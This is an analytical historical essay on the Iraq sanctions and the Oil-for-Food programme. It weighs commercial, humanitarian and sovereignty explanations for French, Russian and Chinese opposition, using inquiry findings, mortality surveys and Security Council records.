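The Independent Inquiry Committee used Iraqi records to reconstruct how Iraq chose its oil buyers. The programme ran in phases of about six months. Before each phase, Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO) revised its list of buyers and sent it to the oil minister. From mid-1998, a council led by Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan then adjusted the list on political grounds. Ramadan handled the allocations for Russia and China, and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz handled those for France. Saddam Hussein approved the final version.

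An established oil company that received an allocation signed a contract and sent a tanker. But Iraq also gave allocations to politicians, parties, former officials and activists, many of whom knew nothing about oil. These recipients named a company to sign the contract for them, so the UN saw only the company's name. The company paid the official price into the UN escrow account, sold the oil to a trader at a premium, and paid the recipient a commission out of the premium.

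Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who led a Russian nationalist party and campaigned against the sanctions, is one of the best-documented cases. Iraqi records list 73 million barrels in his name, and companies loaded over 62 million of them. In September 1997 he wrote to the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow to name a director of the oil company Sidanco as his party's negotiator. The American trading company Bayoil financed at least 28 shipments of the oil. Between May and September 1999, Bayoil paid $1,681,885 to a Liberian company, which sent all but $10 of it to a bank account in Cyprus, marked "in favor of Igor Lebedev", the name of Zhirinovsky's son. Zhirinovsky denied receiving any financial reward.

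From the autumn of 2000, Iraq told buyers to pay a secret surcharge on every barrel, outside the escrow account. The surcharge began at 10 cents, and at the end of the year Iraq tried to raise it to 50. Buyers refused, so Iraq reduced it to 25 or 30 cents and later to 15, then dropped it in the autumn of 2002. Iraq collected $228.8 million, some through banks in Jordan and Lebanon and some in cash at its embassies. Over $52 million went through the embassy in Moscow, as RFE/RL (2005) reported when the inquiry published its findings.

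Iraq made far more money from kickbacks on the goods it bought. In mid-1999 it began charging suppliers inflated fees for transport inside the country, and a year later it added a general charge of about 10 percent, often disguised as "after-sales service". A supplier selling $1 million of medical equipment could write a contract for $1.1 million, secretly pay Iraq $100,000 and recover it from the escrow account when the UN paid the bill. This turned relief money into cash that the Iraqi government could spend as it liked. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that the kickbacks brought in about $1.55 billion and linked them to contracts of 2,253 companies, though it cautioned that a listed company might not have known about the payments.

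Surcharges and kickbacks explain little about why governments opposed the sanctions, though they get much of the attention in accounts of Oil-for-Food. The money went from companies to Iraq, which made the trade less profitable for honest and dishonest firms alike. The companies linked to kickbacks, including Siemens of Germany and Volvo of Sweden, also came from many countries with different policies. If Iraq bought political support, it did so by choosing who got the contracts and allocations.

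### What Iraq expected in return

At first Iraq sold oil to almost anyone. Its oil industry was in poor condition and the UN scheme was untested, so the oil minister, Amer Rashid, was keen to deal with any company that would send a ship. The first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt of Coastal Petroleum. Russian companies were the largest buyers from the first phase, which suggests they would have bought a lot of Iraqi oil even without political favour.

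This changed in 1997. Rashid told the Iraq Survey Group that Aziz and Ramadan proposed to him early that year that Iraq sell only to "friendly" buyers, meaning countries that would help lift the sanctions or people who could influence their governments. Saddam ordered it. SOMO's June 1997 list has a category for "friendly countries" and another for "special requests", which has only five names. Iraq tightened the system in June 1998, when it denied American, British and Japanese companies direct allocations because their governments wanted to keep the sanctions. It favoured French, Russian and Chinese companies because their governments opposed the sanctions and held permanent seats on the Council.

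Iraq's intention is well established, since officials described it and internal documents confirm it. It's less clear whether the people who received oil had to do anything in return.

In the most incriminating account, Tariq Aziz told the Iraq Survey Group that he had personally awarded large allocations to several French individuals. He said both sides understood that the recipients would repay Iraq by working to lift the sanctions or by opposing American initiatives in the Security Council. A former Iraqi official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that recipients did not have to promise a specific favour and that general support for Iraq was often enough. Rashid told the committee that Iraq sometimes increased an allocation as the recipient campaigned more against the sanctions.

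Aziz was a prisoner at the time, and *Regime Strategic Intent* warns that detainees facing prosecution often tried to minimise their own part and shift the blame. His statement is somewhat more credible than most because he was describing his own part. But he was talking about private individuals, and a deal with a retired politician did not commit the French government.

Jean-Bernard Mérimée, France's ambassador to the UN from 1991 to 1995, argued in 1995 that the Council should start lifting the oil embargo once the inspectors were satisfied. Iraq later allocated him about six million barrels. He admitted to one sale, which earned him $165,725, or eight cents a barrel, and said that Aziz had offered him the oil as a personal gesture because he had been a "fair negotiator". His name first appeared on an Iraqi list in August 2001, six years after he had left the post. Unless someone had promised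 him the oil long before, it was a reward for a position that France had already taken, so the allocation does not prove that Iraq bought French diplomacy.

Another former French diplomat, Serge Boidevaix, openly used his government's policy to seek more oil, and he did not need to change that policy to profit from it. In October 1999 he asked SOMO for more than the five million barrels he had, and reminded it that France had proposed letting Iraq export oil without limit.

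Iraq also withheld oil from the market, hoping that higher prices would put pressure on the Council. It stopped exports in late 1999 to prevent the Council from passing Resolution 1284, and again in mid-2001 to stop the American and British smart sanctions plan. In 1999 the price rose by a little over a dollar a barrel and the resolution passed anyway. In 2001 the price fell from $25 in May to $23 in July. Britain and the United States dropped their plan that summer, but Russia's threatened veto explains this much better than the halt in exports. Iraq had more success with a smaller demand in early 2000. It cut exports, and the UN then released spare parts for its oil industry.

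From late 2000, Iraq largely stopped favouring its friends because it had decided that it needed cash more than influence. The surcharge drove away many of its regular customers, including the largest French ones. In the next phase, four traders financed over 60 percent of the oil, which they bought mainly through companies registered in Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Italy and Malaysia.

### What the governments knew

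The evidence is strongest for Russia. At the start of each phase, its energy ministry generally sent Baghdad a list of which Russian companies should receive oil and how much. One list, dated 25 May 1999, carries the ministry's seal and the minister's signature, and Russian officials did not dispute its authenticity. They told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the ministry had only nominated companies and had not divided the oil among them. That is hard to believe, because in a March 1999 letter Iraq's deputy oil minister turned down Tatneft's request for more oil on the grounds that the Russian ministry had not allocated it any.

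The Russian foreign ministry promoted Russian companies in Baghdad as well, and Ivanov raised Russia's financial losses in his letter to Annan, the head of the UN. Moscow clearly knew what it stood to gain and was fairly open about it.

French officials also seem to have known that French companies received special treatment. The Swiss trader Vitol bought oil as "Vitol France", a company that didn't exist, and other foreign firms set up French offices to get the same advantage. In October 1998, according to an Iraqi government letter, a French official complained to an Iraqi official in Paris that British and American companies were exploiting Iraq's preference for French ones. Ramadan responded in November by ordering Iraqi ministries to check where such companies were really registered. If the letter is accurate, France wanted to keep the preference for its own firms, which shows an interest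 in the trade. But a trade official would probably have made the same complaint even if France had opposed the sanctions on humanitarian grounds alone.

The evidence for China is thinner but points the same way. State-owned companies did much of China's business with Iraq. In August 1994, China's deputy foreign minister promised to help end the "unfair blockade" and said his country wanted more commercial ties with Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

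### Whether the positions followed the money

Putting the commercial events next to the diplomatic ones shows which of them could have caused the opposition.

| Date | Trade and contracts | Position on sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | Total and Elf discuss two giant oil fields with Baghdad | France and Russia vote with the United States |
| August–September 1994 | China says it wants more trade; Russia and Iraq sign a $10 billion cooperation agreement | All three countries question whether the sanctions should continue |
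| 1997 | Saddam Hussein orders sales to "friendly" buyers; Russian and Chinese companies sign oil field contracts | All three abstain on Resolution 1134 in October, then vote for the travel ban in November |
| June 1998 | Iraq stops direct allocations to American, British and Japanese companies | In September, all three vote to suspend the sanctions reviews |
| Late 2000–mid-2001 | Iraq puts surcharge income ahead of political favours | Russia threatens to veto smart sanctions |

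The allocations came too late to have started the opposition, since Iraq did not systematically favour France, Russia and China until almost four years after they began questioning the sanctions. The allocations also had no obvious effect on votes. A few months after Iraq shut out American and British companies, all three countries voted to suspend the reviews that might have led to the end of the sanctions.

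The hope of future contracts is a more plausible motive, because it came early enough. French oil companies sent representatives to Baghdad in mid-1991, months after the Gulf War. In September 1994, Russia signed its cooperation agreement on oil and industry. James Placke, an American oil specialist, told the Monitor at the time that the motive was "just as crass as it appears to be".

The French dates fit poorly with Placke's view. France supported the sanctions for about three years while its companies were discussing the fields, so the prospect of oil was not enough to turn it against the sanctions. A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that the fields were worthless until there was a realistic chance of lifting the sanctions, and that this came only in 1994, when Rolf Ekeus reported that his monitoring system was in place. That is reasonable, but it makes the timing much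 less useful as evidence, because progress on disarmament would also have prompted a government that cared about Iraqi civilians, or about the wording of paragraph 22, to speak up in 1994.

Comparing the three countries further supports the commercial explanation. Russia had the largest stakes and opposed the sanctions most strongly. France and China bought similar amounts of Iraqi oil, but Iraq had promised France far bigger fields, and France took more of the diplomatic lead. This suggests that the promised fields mattered more than current purchases. With only three countries, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. China generally preferred to let others lead at the Council, and would probably have done so here whatever fields Iraq had offered it.

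### Countries that profited and still backed Washington

If trade with Iraq was enough to turn a government against the sanctions, it should have worked on the United States too. Early in the programme, Ramadan and Rashid persuaded Saddam to allocate oil to American companies in the hope of softening American policy. The policy did not change, and according to Ramadan, Iraq then gave the oil to Russian companies.

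American businesses still profited from Iraqi oil. They financed and bought much of the oil that Russian companies had contracted for, and Fitz and Keliher cite a Brookings Institution estimate that nearly half of Iraq's oil ended up in the United States. Washington remained the sanctions' strongest defender, but it was hard to influence commercially because it had fought Iraq in 1991 and kept forces in the region. Profits too small to change its position might still have influenced an undecided government.

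Australia is a better comparison because it had less at stake in the Gulf. Its wheat exporter, AWB, was among the programme's biggest food suppliers, and the Independent Inquiry Committee listed it among the companies whose contracts involved kickbacks. Yet the Australian government backed American policy on Iraq and sent troops to the 2003 invasion.

Australia's support for the sanctions is consistent with a commercial motive, because AWB was already selling Australian wheat under the Oil-for-Food Programme and did not need the embargo to end. That motive less easily explains why Australia joined the war, which put the existing contracts at risk. Iraq had less reason to court Australia, which had no Security Council veto, but the Iraqi wheat market was still worth a great deal to Australian farmers.

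### How far money explains French and Russian policy

The case against an oil explanation is stronger for France than for Russia. French purchases were a tiny part of French trade, and two companies, Total and SOCAP, accounted for about 74 percent of them. Diwan and Mohamedi, who called a purely economic reading of French policy "simplistic" in MERIP, were oil specialists with no obvious reason to play down oil's importance. They pointed to France's fear that a breakup of Iraq would strengthen Iran, its alarm about Islamic fundamentalism, and its wish to regain influence in a region the United States had come to dominate. Easing the oil embargo served all of these aims.

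Diwan and Mohamedi still considered oil relevant. They described the two promised fields in detail and reported that French officials resented losing contracts to American and British firms after the Gulf War, just as France faced the indefinite loss of its market in Iraq. France had both commercial and strategic reasons to want the same policy. The oil fields probably hardened its opposition, but its fear of Iran and its wish for influence could well have produced similar opposition without them.

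Money very likely mattered in Russia's case. The debt was large, Russian companies held most of the contracts for future fields, ministries managed the oil trade directly, and Ivanov complained openly about the losses. *Regime Strategic Intent* similarly finds that commercial interests gave Russia a reason to support Iraq, but that its political and strategic interests limited that support. It describes the results of Iraq's strategy as mixed at best. This fits Russia's voting record of many abstentions and no vetoes.

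## The suffering of Iraqi civilians

The humanitarian argument against the sanctions began with Iraq's dependence on oil. Before 1990, oil earned about 95 percent of Iraq's foreign currency, and the country imported up to two-thirds of its food, according to the United Nations' *Report of the second panel* (1999), which the Security Council ordered. Banning oil exports therefore cut off the money for food, medicine and spare parts for water plants. Ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in policy, went short, while the officials who decided whether to cooperate with weapons inspectors did not. Critics concluded that the embargo put little pressure on those officials.

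### Early warnings

In March 1991, after bombing had wrecked much of Iraq's infrastructure, UN Under-Secretary-General Martti Ahtisaari wrote that the country had fallen back to a "pre-industrial age". Global Policy Forum's *Iraq Sanctions* (2002), a joint report by a group of NGOs, quotes him and adds that another UN envoy, Sadruddin Aga Khan, estimated in July 1991 that restoring pre-war conditions would cost $22 billion. Later that year, an international team of researchers surveyed Iraqi households and estimated that the death rate of young children had tripled in the first eight months of 1991, a period that included a war and two uprisings.

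France and Russia had most of this information when they supported the sanctions. In March 1992, France's ambassador told the Council that his government could not accept "an easing or lifting of sanctions", and Russia's ambassador demanded that Iraq comply immediately and in full, as the historian Samuel Helfont recounts in *Ba‘thist Iraq at the End of History*. Both governments began to question the embargo in 1994. The two most alarming studies of Iraqi children came out in 1995 and 1999, too late to have caused that change.

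The timing is still consistent with a humanitarian motive. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell oil for food and Baghdad refused, so a French diplomat who cared about Iraqi civilians could have blamed Saddam Hussein and waited for him to give in, which he still had not done by 1994. But the timing also fits the progress on disarmament and the promised oil fields.

The three governments' votes on Haiti are harder to reconcile with a general objection to harmful sanctions. In May 1994, France, Russia and China joined a unanimous Council vote for a near-total trade embargo on Haiti, a much poorer country, where public health researchers had already warned that earlier sanctions were killing children. That embargo had a clear condition for ending, the return of the elected president, and it ended within months. Perhaps the three governments would tolerate harm to civilians for a short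 time but not indefinitely.

### What governments knew by 1999

In January 1999, the Council set up the humanitarian panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim. Its members, all UN officials, had no time to visit Iraq and relied on reports from UN agencies, the Red Cross and others. They found that the daily food supply had fallen from 3,120 calories a person before the war to 1,093 in 1994–95, and that the Oil-for-Food Programme had since raised it to about 2,030. Malnutrition among children under five had risen from 12 percent in 1991 to 23 percent in 1996, and only 41 percent of Iraqis had regular access to clean water. The panel knew that Baghdad might be exaggerating for propaganda, but judged that this did not change the overall picture, because so many separate sources agreed.

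The panel also concluded that Oil-for-Food could not solve the problem, even if every shipment arrived on time. Much of the illness came from broken water and sewage systems, which more food and medicine would not repair. Restoring the power grid alone would cost about $7 billion, while the programme had $1.79 billion for all humanitarian supplies in its six-month phase at the time. A government in the sanctions debate could therefore reasonably support the relief programme and still think it inadequate.

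Two officials who ran the UN's relief work in Baghdad came to the same view and resigned in protest. Denis Halliday, from Ireland, left in 1998. His German successor, Hans von Sponeck, announced his resignation in February 2000. Each had worked for the UN for more than thirty years, and neither had an oil contract to protect, so their protest is better evidence of sincere alarm than any ambassador's speech. But it is little help in explaining why France or Russia opposed the sanctions.

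### The child mortality survey

The most influential numbers came from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, in August 1999. Its *1999 Iraq Child and Maternal Mortality Survey* covers central and southern Iraq, which Saddam Hussein's government controlled. The organisers sampled about 24,000 households across all districts, using address lists from the 1997 census. Interviewers asked each woman aged 15 to 49 who had ever been married for the date of every birth and, if the child had died, the age at death. Statisticians can use such birth histories to calculate death rates for many years before a survey.

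The Iraqi health service provided the staff, including 154 interviewers, all women who had recently graduated from medical school. UNICEF took precautions against tampering. Interviewers wrote in ballpoint pen so that any changes would show, an international consultant watched the data entry, and staff sent UNICEF's office a copy of the files at the end of each day. A panel of outside experts found no problems.

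In the centre and south of Iraq, 56 of every 1,000 children born died before the age of five in 1984–89, 92 in 1989–94 and 131 in 1994–99. In the Kurdish north, which Baghdad did not control, UNICEF itself supervised a parallel survey, which showed that child mortality had fallen sharply after 1991. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah, 2000), published in *The Lancet*, analyses the results in detail, based on interviews with 23,105 women in the centre and south and 14,035 in the north.

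UNICEF's director said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. This figure is based on a hypothetical trend and includes the effects of the war, but people often quoted it as a count of children killed by sanctions. Both sides used UNICEF's survey selectively. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) describes how Iraq's UN representative spoke of "genocide", while American and British spokesmen ignored the sanctions and blamed Saddam Hussein.

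### The revision

After the 2003 invasion, researchers could survey Iraqis without the involvement of Saddam Hussein's government. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) compared three of these surveys with ones from before the invasion.

| Survey | Who ran it | Size | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, national | International team of researchers | 16,076 births | 43 in 1986–90; 128 in January–August 1991 |
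| 1995, Baghdad | UN food agency, with Iraqi government fieldworkers | Small | 33 before the sanctions; about 245 after |
| 1999, centre and south | UNICEF, with Iraqi government fieldworkers | 24,000 households | 56 in 1984–89; 131 in 1994–99 |
| 2004, national | Iraqi planning ministry, with UN funding and Norwegian help | 21,000 households | About 40 in 1995–2000 |
| 2006, national | UNICEF and the new government's health ministry | 18,000 households | About 40 in 1995–2000 |
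| 2011, national | UNICEF and the new government's health ministry | 36,000 households | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

The later surveys show a slight rise in child mortality around 1991 and no lasting surge. Dyson and Cetorelli, both at the London School of Economics, conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted.

The three later surveys are strong evidence that child mortality did not double. People often fail to report children who died long ago, and the organisers of the 2004 survey were so worried about this that they interviewed every household again, but the rate stayed low. For the 1999 figure to be right, the later surveys would each have had to miss about two of every three deaths.

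The evidence that Baghdad deliberately falsified the data is less direct. Dyson and Cetorelli have no order or confession, and infer the fraud from the size of the gap and from who supplied the fieldworkers. They suggest it could have happened during the interviews or the data entry, though the interviews seem more likely because a foreign consultant was watching the data entry. There was also a precedent in the 1995 Baghdad survey, which had led its researchers to estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers went back in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths, and found that some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

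The advocacy group GICJ rejects the revision in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, recalling that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost every day. They would have done so at either rate, because even at 40 deaths per 1,000 births, Iraq would have lost more than 70 young children a day.

Even on the revised figures, the sanctions may have done serious harm. Child mortality in neighbouring countries kept falling while Iraq made little progress. Tony Blair, citing the old survey in 2010, equated a rate of 130 per 1,000 with about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies roughly 690,000 births a year. Nobody knows whether Iraq's rate would have fallen further without the sanctions, but a further fall of 10 per 1,000 would have meant about 7,000 fewer child deaths a year. Dyson and Cetorelli attribute most of Iraq's poor record to Saddam Hussein's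 rule as a whole and only a very small part to the sanctions. The economist Michael Spagat also rejects the claim that child deaths surged, but he wrote in an exchange on ZNetwork that he thinks the sanctions caused "a lot of pain".

Newer research on other countries gives a rough sense of scale. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and estimates that sanctions raise the death rate of children under five by about 9 percent. At Iraq's level of mortality, that would be three or four more deaths per 1,000 births. Rodríguez and his colleagues found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions, but they warn that their data can't rule out a large one. Few countries in the study faced an embargo as complete as Iraq's, so the average may understate the effect there.

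### Believing the survey in 1999

Governments that cited the UNICEF survey may still have been sincere, because in 1999 they had good reason to believe it. The survey had a large sample, a standard questionnaire and the approval of outside experts. The Amorim panel had just reported that child mortality had more than tripled since 1989, a figure that also looks far too high now.

Tim Dyson's change of mind shows how easy the mistake was to make. In *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* (2006), he still described child mortality after 1991 as "greatly elevated" and questioned work that put the excess deaths much lower. He changed his view in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), once he had results from two new surveys. A French diplomat in 1999 could hardly have known that the lower figures were right, since a leading demographer still did not accept them in 2006.

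Doubts about the estimate of 567,000 deaths have been public since 1997, when one of its authors published them in *The Lancet*. Anyone who quoted the number after that without mentioning them was either careless or dishonest.

France had already opposed the oil embargo for about five years when the survey appeared, so the survey can't have started that opposition, even if French diplomats sincerely believed its findings. At most it gave them a better argument and strengthened their conviction.

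### Iraq's influence campaign

The Iraqi government worked hard to turn civilian suffering into pressure on foreign governments. Helfont documented this in his 2023 book *Iraq Against the World*, using files of the ruling Ba'ath Party that became available after the invasion. The book and his earlier paper both describe how party officials saw propaganda value in contrasting American talk of a "new world order" with what they called "the disaster of the Iraqi children". They tried to stir up public anger in important countries, while Baghdad offered contracts to businesses and politicians there. In his account, both France and Russia felt pressure from the public and from these businesses and politicians.

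The political scientist Marc Lynch reviewed Helfont's book in his newsletter, abuaardvark, twenty years after interviewing diplomats and activists about the sanctions. He found it convincing on what Iraq tried to do. He stressed that Helfont does not claim to know how much difference Iraq's efforts made, and does not treat opponents of the sanctions as Saddam Hussein's stooges. Lynch had met some activists who seemed mercenary, but many others were simply outraged, and he thought they were right to be. He also asked whether the Security Council would have split without Iraq's efforts, particularly once the United States openly sought regime change.

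Iraq's propaganda campaign mostly used concern for civilians that people would have had anyway. Ahtisaari wrote his report weeks after the war. In May 1999, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned of a "steady deterioration of living conditions", in a statement quoted by Human Rights Watch (2000). Both could see for themselves that the water plants were broken.

But if Dyson and Cetorelli are right, Iraq did create the belief that child mortality had more than doubled, making a real crisis look much worse. The deception mattered for people who turned against the embargo because they believed half a million children had died, but not for those who would have opposed it over hunger and dirty water alone.

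Public concern about Iraqi suffering could also have led a government to oppose the sanctions even if its ministers cared little themselves. A member of France's Assemblée nationale cited alarming reports about malnourished Iraqi children when asking the government whether it would seek to suspend the embargo. If ministers opposed the sanctions to satisfy voters upset by such reports, the humanitarian explanation would still be right about France, because the suffering would have caused the policy.

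### Baghdad's share and the Council's

Supporters of the sanctions often argued that Saddam Hussein alone was to blame. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said in January 1999 that if Iraqis went hungry, it was because of Saddam. There was plenty of evidence against Baghdad. It had refused to sell oil for food for five years. At the end of January 1999, about $275 million worth of medicines and medical supplies sat in government warehouses. In 1997 the government added infant formula to the food ration against UNICEF's advice. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) reports that bottle-feeding then increased, which is dangerous where the water is dirty.

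Defenders of the sanctions also pointed out that the Kurdish north, under the same embargo, was doing better. The United Nations panel agreed that UN agencies distributed food and medicine there more efficiently than Baghdad did elsewhere. But the north also received more money per person, and smugglers could cross its border more easily. The UN gave the north cash for local costs but gave none to the centre and south, because the Council would not let Baghdad handle the money. The comparison is therefore some evidence of Iraqi misgovernment, but it doesn't show that the sanctions were blameless.

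The panel held both the Iraqi government and the Security Council responsible. It criticised the government's performance and said it could not tell how many of the delays were deliberate. It also wrote that Iraqis would not have suffered such deprivation without the war and the Council's prolonged measures. Both judgements still look sound, although the panel's mortality figures do not. The Iraqi government could have relieved much of the suffering at any time, and the Council knew that the government probably wouldn't do so.

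### The French plan of January 1999

On 13 January 1999, a month after the American and British air strikes, France proposed that the Security Council lift the oil embargo on Iraq. The Irish Times' *France seeks to lift oil embargo and control arms* quotes the French paper's argument that the embargo no longer had any reason to exist. The Council would keep the arms embargo and replace the search for old weapons with long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from building new ones. According to RFE/RL, a second system would monitor Iraq's finances so that oil money did not pay for arms.

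Critics objected mainly that the French plan would have let Iraq, instead of the UN, hold the oil revenue while others checked how it was spent. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that Saddam Hussein could then cut spending on food and medicine to pay for his own priorities. The medicine in the warehouses made this a serious objection.

The United States made its own offer the next day. It would drop the limit on Oil-for-Food sales but keep UN control of the revenue, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek End to Iraqi Oil Limits* (1999) reported. A government that cared only about civilians should have liked that arrangement, but at the time it would have changed almost nothing. With low prices and worn-out equipment, Iraq could sell only about $3.1 billion of oil every six months, well below the existing limit. France could reject the American offer as inadequate without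 having any thought of Total's oil fields. (The offer would have been worth more a year later, after oil prices had recovered.)

In March the Amorim panel suggested a compromise between the two plans, in which foreign companies could invest in Iraqi oil production but the revenue would still go to the UN account. Diplomats expected the United States and Britain to object even to that, according to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum. The compromise would have raised more money for relief without giving Baghdad control of it, and French companies would also have got their oil fields.

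The French plan fits the commercial and sovereignty explanations somewhat better than the humanitarian one. France could have proposed investment under UN control, with some cash for local costs in the centre and south. Instead it proposed giving Iraq back all its income, which would have helped civilians only if its government chose to spend the money on them. The plan would also have helped Iraq's creditors and restored much of the country's independence.

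France did not write the plan to please Baghdad, and Iraq's vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, criticised it. In remarks republished by Global Policy Forum, French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said he wanted to lift the oil embargo but not all the sanctions. When the Americans complained that the plan treated Iraq as already disarmed, ambassador Alain Dejammet replied that it was meant to get inspectors back into the country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN's weary squeeze on Iraq*. Russia went further and called for an end to the UN sanctions, the Jamestown Foundation reported that week.

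France made its most dramatic humanitarian protest in December 1999, when the Council renewed Oil-for-Food for only one week while it tried to agree on Resolution 1284. France refused to take part in the vote. Reuters' *Iraq Vote Discredits United Nations* (1999) reported the French foreign ministry as saying that nobody could carry out such a text and that it would do nothing for Iraq's "catastrophic" situation. The complaint was fair, since officials can't plan food imports a week at a time. But France gave up very little by protesting, because the renewal passed anyway.

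### Who blocked the goods

Holds on contracts were the easiest part of the system for France, Russia and China to attack on humanitarian grounds. According to UN figures, the 661 Committee had about $1.5 billion of goods on hold in early 2000 and over $5 billion in mid-2002. The Global Policy Forum report says that the United States imposed almost all of the holds; Britain placed most of the rest. The two governments feared that Iraq would use pumps, chemicals and electrical equipment to make weapons. Iraq also needed these goods to repair its water and power systems, which the panel considered essential for reducing disease.

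France, Russia and China regularly objected to the holds. Their companies were selling many of the blocked goods, so either a commercial or a humanitarian motive would have led them to object, and their objections are weak evidence for either motive. If French diplomats had pressed equally hard for the release of water pumps sold by a country with no seat on the committee, that would be stronger evidence of a humanitarian motive.

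Holds caused only part of the shortage. By August 2002, less than 60 percent of the goods ordered since the programme began had reached Iraq, partly because slow suppliers and poor Iraqi planning delayed deliveries.

### Surcharges and kickbacks

Iraq's surcharges on oil and kickbacks on imports took money that could have gone to civilians, so a government with humanitarian motives should have wanted to stop them. But the 661 Committee could act against them only if all its members agreed.

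Hardly any government tried to stop the kickbacks. American officials later told Congress that they had raised the subject in 2001 and that other members had wanted proof. The United States and Britain blocked billions of dollars of goods over possible military uses, but rarely if ever blocked a contract because the price looked inflated. They also tolerated illegal oil sales to Jordan and Turkey, both American allies, and those sales earned Iraq more than the surcharges and kickbacks did. Inaction on kickbacks therefore doesn't distinguish France, Russia and China from the United States and Britain. Even a government that cared only about civilians might have hesitated to delay a shipment of medicine over a suspicious price.

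The committee did more about surcharges. In December 2000, its members agreed to warn oil buyers not to pay them, but many kept paying. In 2001 the United States and Britain began withholding approval of Iraq's oil prices until after buyers had loaded the oil. The official price could then follow the market closely, which left traders little profit from which to pay the surcharges. Traders also had to load oil without knowing what it would cost. Many stopped buying, and the relief programme lost a great deal of income.

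France, Russia and China opposed this pricing method and had a good humanitarian argument. The surcharges amounted to only about 1 percent of Iraq's yearly oil sales, so if the method reduced sales by much more than that, the relief programme lost more money than the surcharges were worth. Washington could answer that Saddam Hussein might spend the surcharge money on weapons, whereas the UN controlled the rest of the money from these sales.

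But the three governments showed little urgency about finding a better way to stop the surcharges. Russia had the weakest excuse, because its energy ministry helped choose the buyers and much of the surcharge money passed through Moscow.

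## Sovereignty and American force

When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the Russian and Chinese ambassadors to the UN talked mainly about who had the right to order an attack. Commentators often file such speeches under "sovereignty", but that label mixes up three different objections:

- Outsiders may control a state only within limits, and their control should end.
- Only the Security Council may authorise force.
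- No single country, meaning the United States, should dominate world affairs.

Sweden objected only to the lack of Council authority. At the UN Security Council's *3955th Meeting* (1998), held on the night of the attack, the Swedish ambassador said his government would support bombing Iraq as a last resort, but only if the Council decided on it. He did not ask for looser controls on Iraq or complain about American power in general.

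### The best case for each objection

China made the case for limited control most directly. In March 1998 its ambassador, Qin Huasun, told the Council that Iraq had to carry out the resolutions but was still a sovereign state with legitimate security concerns. He added that the Council had to consider lifting the sanctions in good time (United Nations, *Acting Under Chapter VII, Security Council Endorses Memorandum of Understanding*, 1998). Russia's case was more practical. In a November 1997 speech quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Sergei Lavrov said that the Council could treat Iraq's nuclear file as closed, that the missile file was nearly complete, and that the Council ought to recognise such results. Closing the files one at a time would have shown Iraq that it was making progress. France also wanted to end the oil embargo, but with permanent monitoring in its place.

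France, Russia and China all opposed "sanctions without end" and wanted clear benchmarks, according to *Iraqi Weapons Inspections* (Agnew, 2007). None of them claimed that sovereignty entitled Iraq to turn inspectors away. Iraq arguably had little standing to complain about intrusion, because it had started a war, lost it and accepted the ceasefire terms. But those terms also included an end point for the oil embargo, in paragraph 22 of Resolution 687.

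Lavrov said in December 1998 that the Council alone could decide how to restore peace, and that nobody could "assume the functions of a world policeman". France's Alain Dejammet had made the same point more mildly in March, when he said it was up to the Council to judge a country's conduct and take the necessary decisions. The UN Charter supports them, since it allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority. The rule also suits countries with a veto, because a Russian or French veto is worth much less if Washington can bomb without asking the Council.

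The complaint about American predominance has little to do with Iraq itself. In April 1997, Russia and China jointly declared their support for a "multipolar world", in which no country would seek hegemony. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called the United States a "hyperpower" and said in 1999 that France could not accept a politically unipolar world. The most reasonable version of the argument is that a country with no equal will make mistakes that nobody can stop, so others need a way to restrain it.

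### What Iraq could gain by complying

The demand for an end point was partly practical. If the United States meant to keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever he did about his weapons, disarming would not bring Iraq any relief.

Suppose that relief is worth V to the Iraqi government and that complying costs it C, in lost weapons, exposed secrets and humiliation. Let p be the chance of relief if Iraq complies and q the chance if it refuses. The sanctions give Iraq a reason to comply only if

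(p − q) × V > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 and C is 20. If compliance raises the chance of relief from 10 percent to 60 percent, the left side is 50, which is more than C, so Iraq should comply. If Washington will block relief either way, p falls to 10 percent, the same as without compliance, and the left side is zero. Harsher sanctions don't help in that case, because they increase V, which is multiplied by zero.

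American officials gave Iraq good reason to think that p was low. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 the new secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations (*Policy Speech on Iraq*, 1997). She argued that Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every resolution, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions "will never be peaceful". Together these statements ruled out relief while he remained in power. She added that a change of government in Iraq could change American policy.

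Iraq protested the next day, in the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), that Albright's position contradicted paragraph 22. Its objection had merit with regard to the oil embargo.

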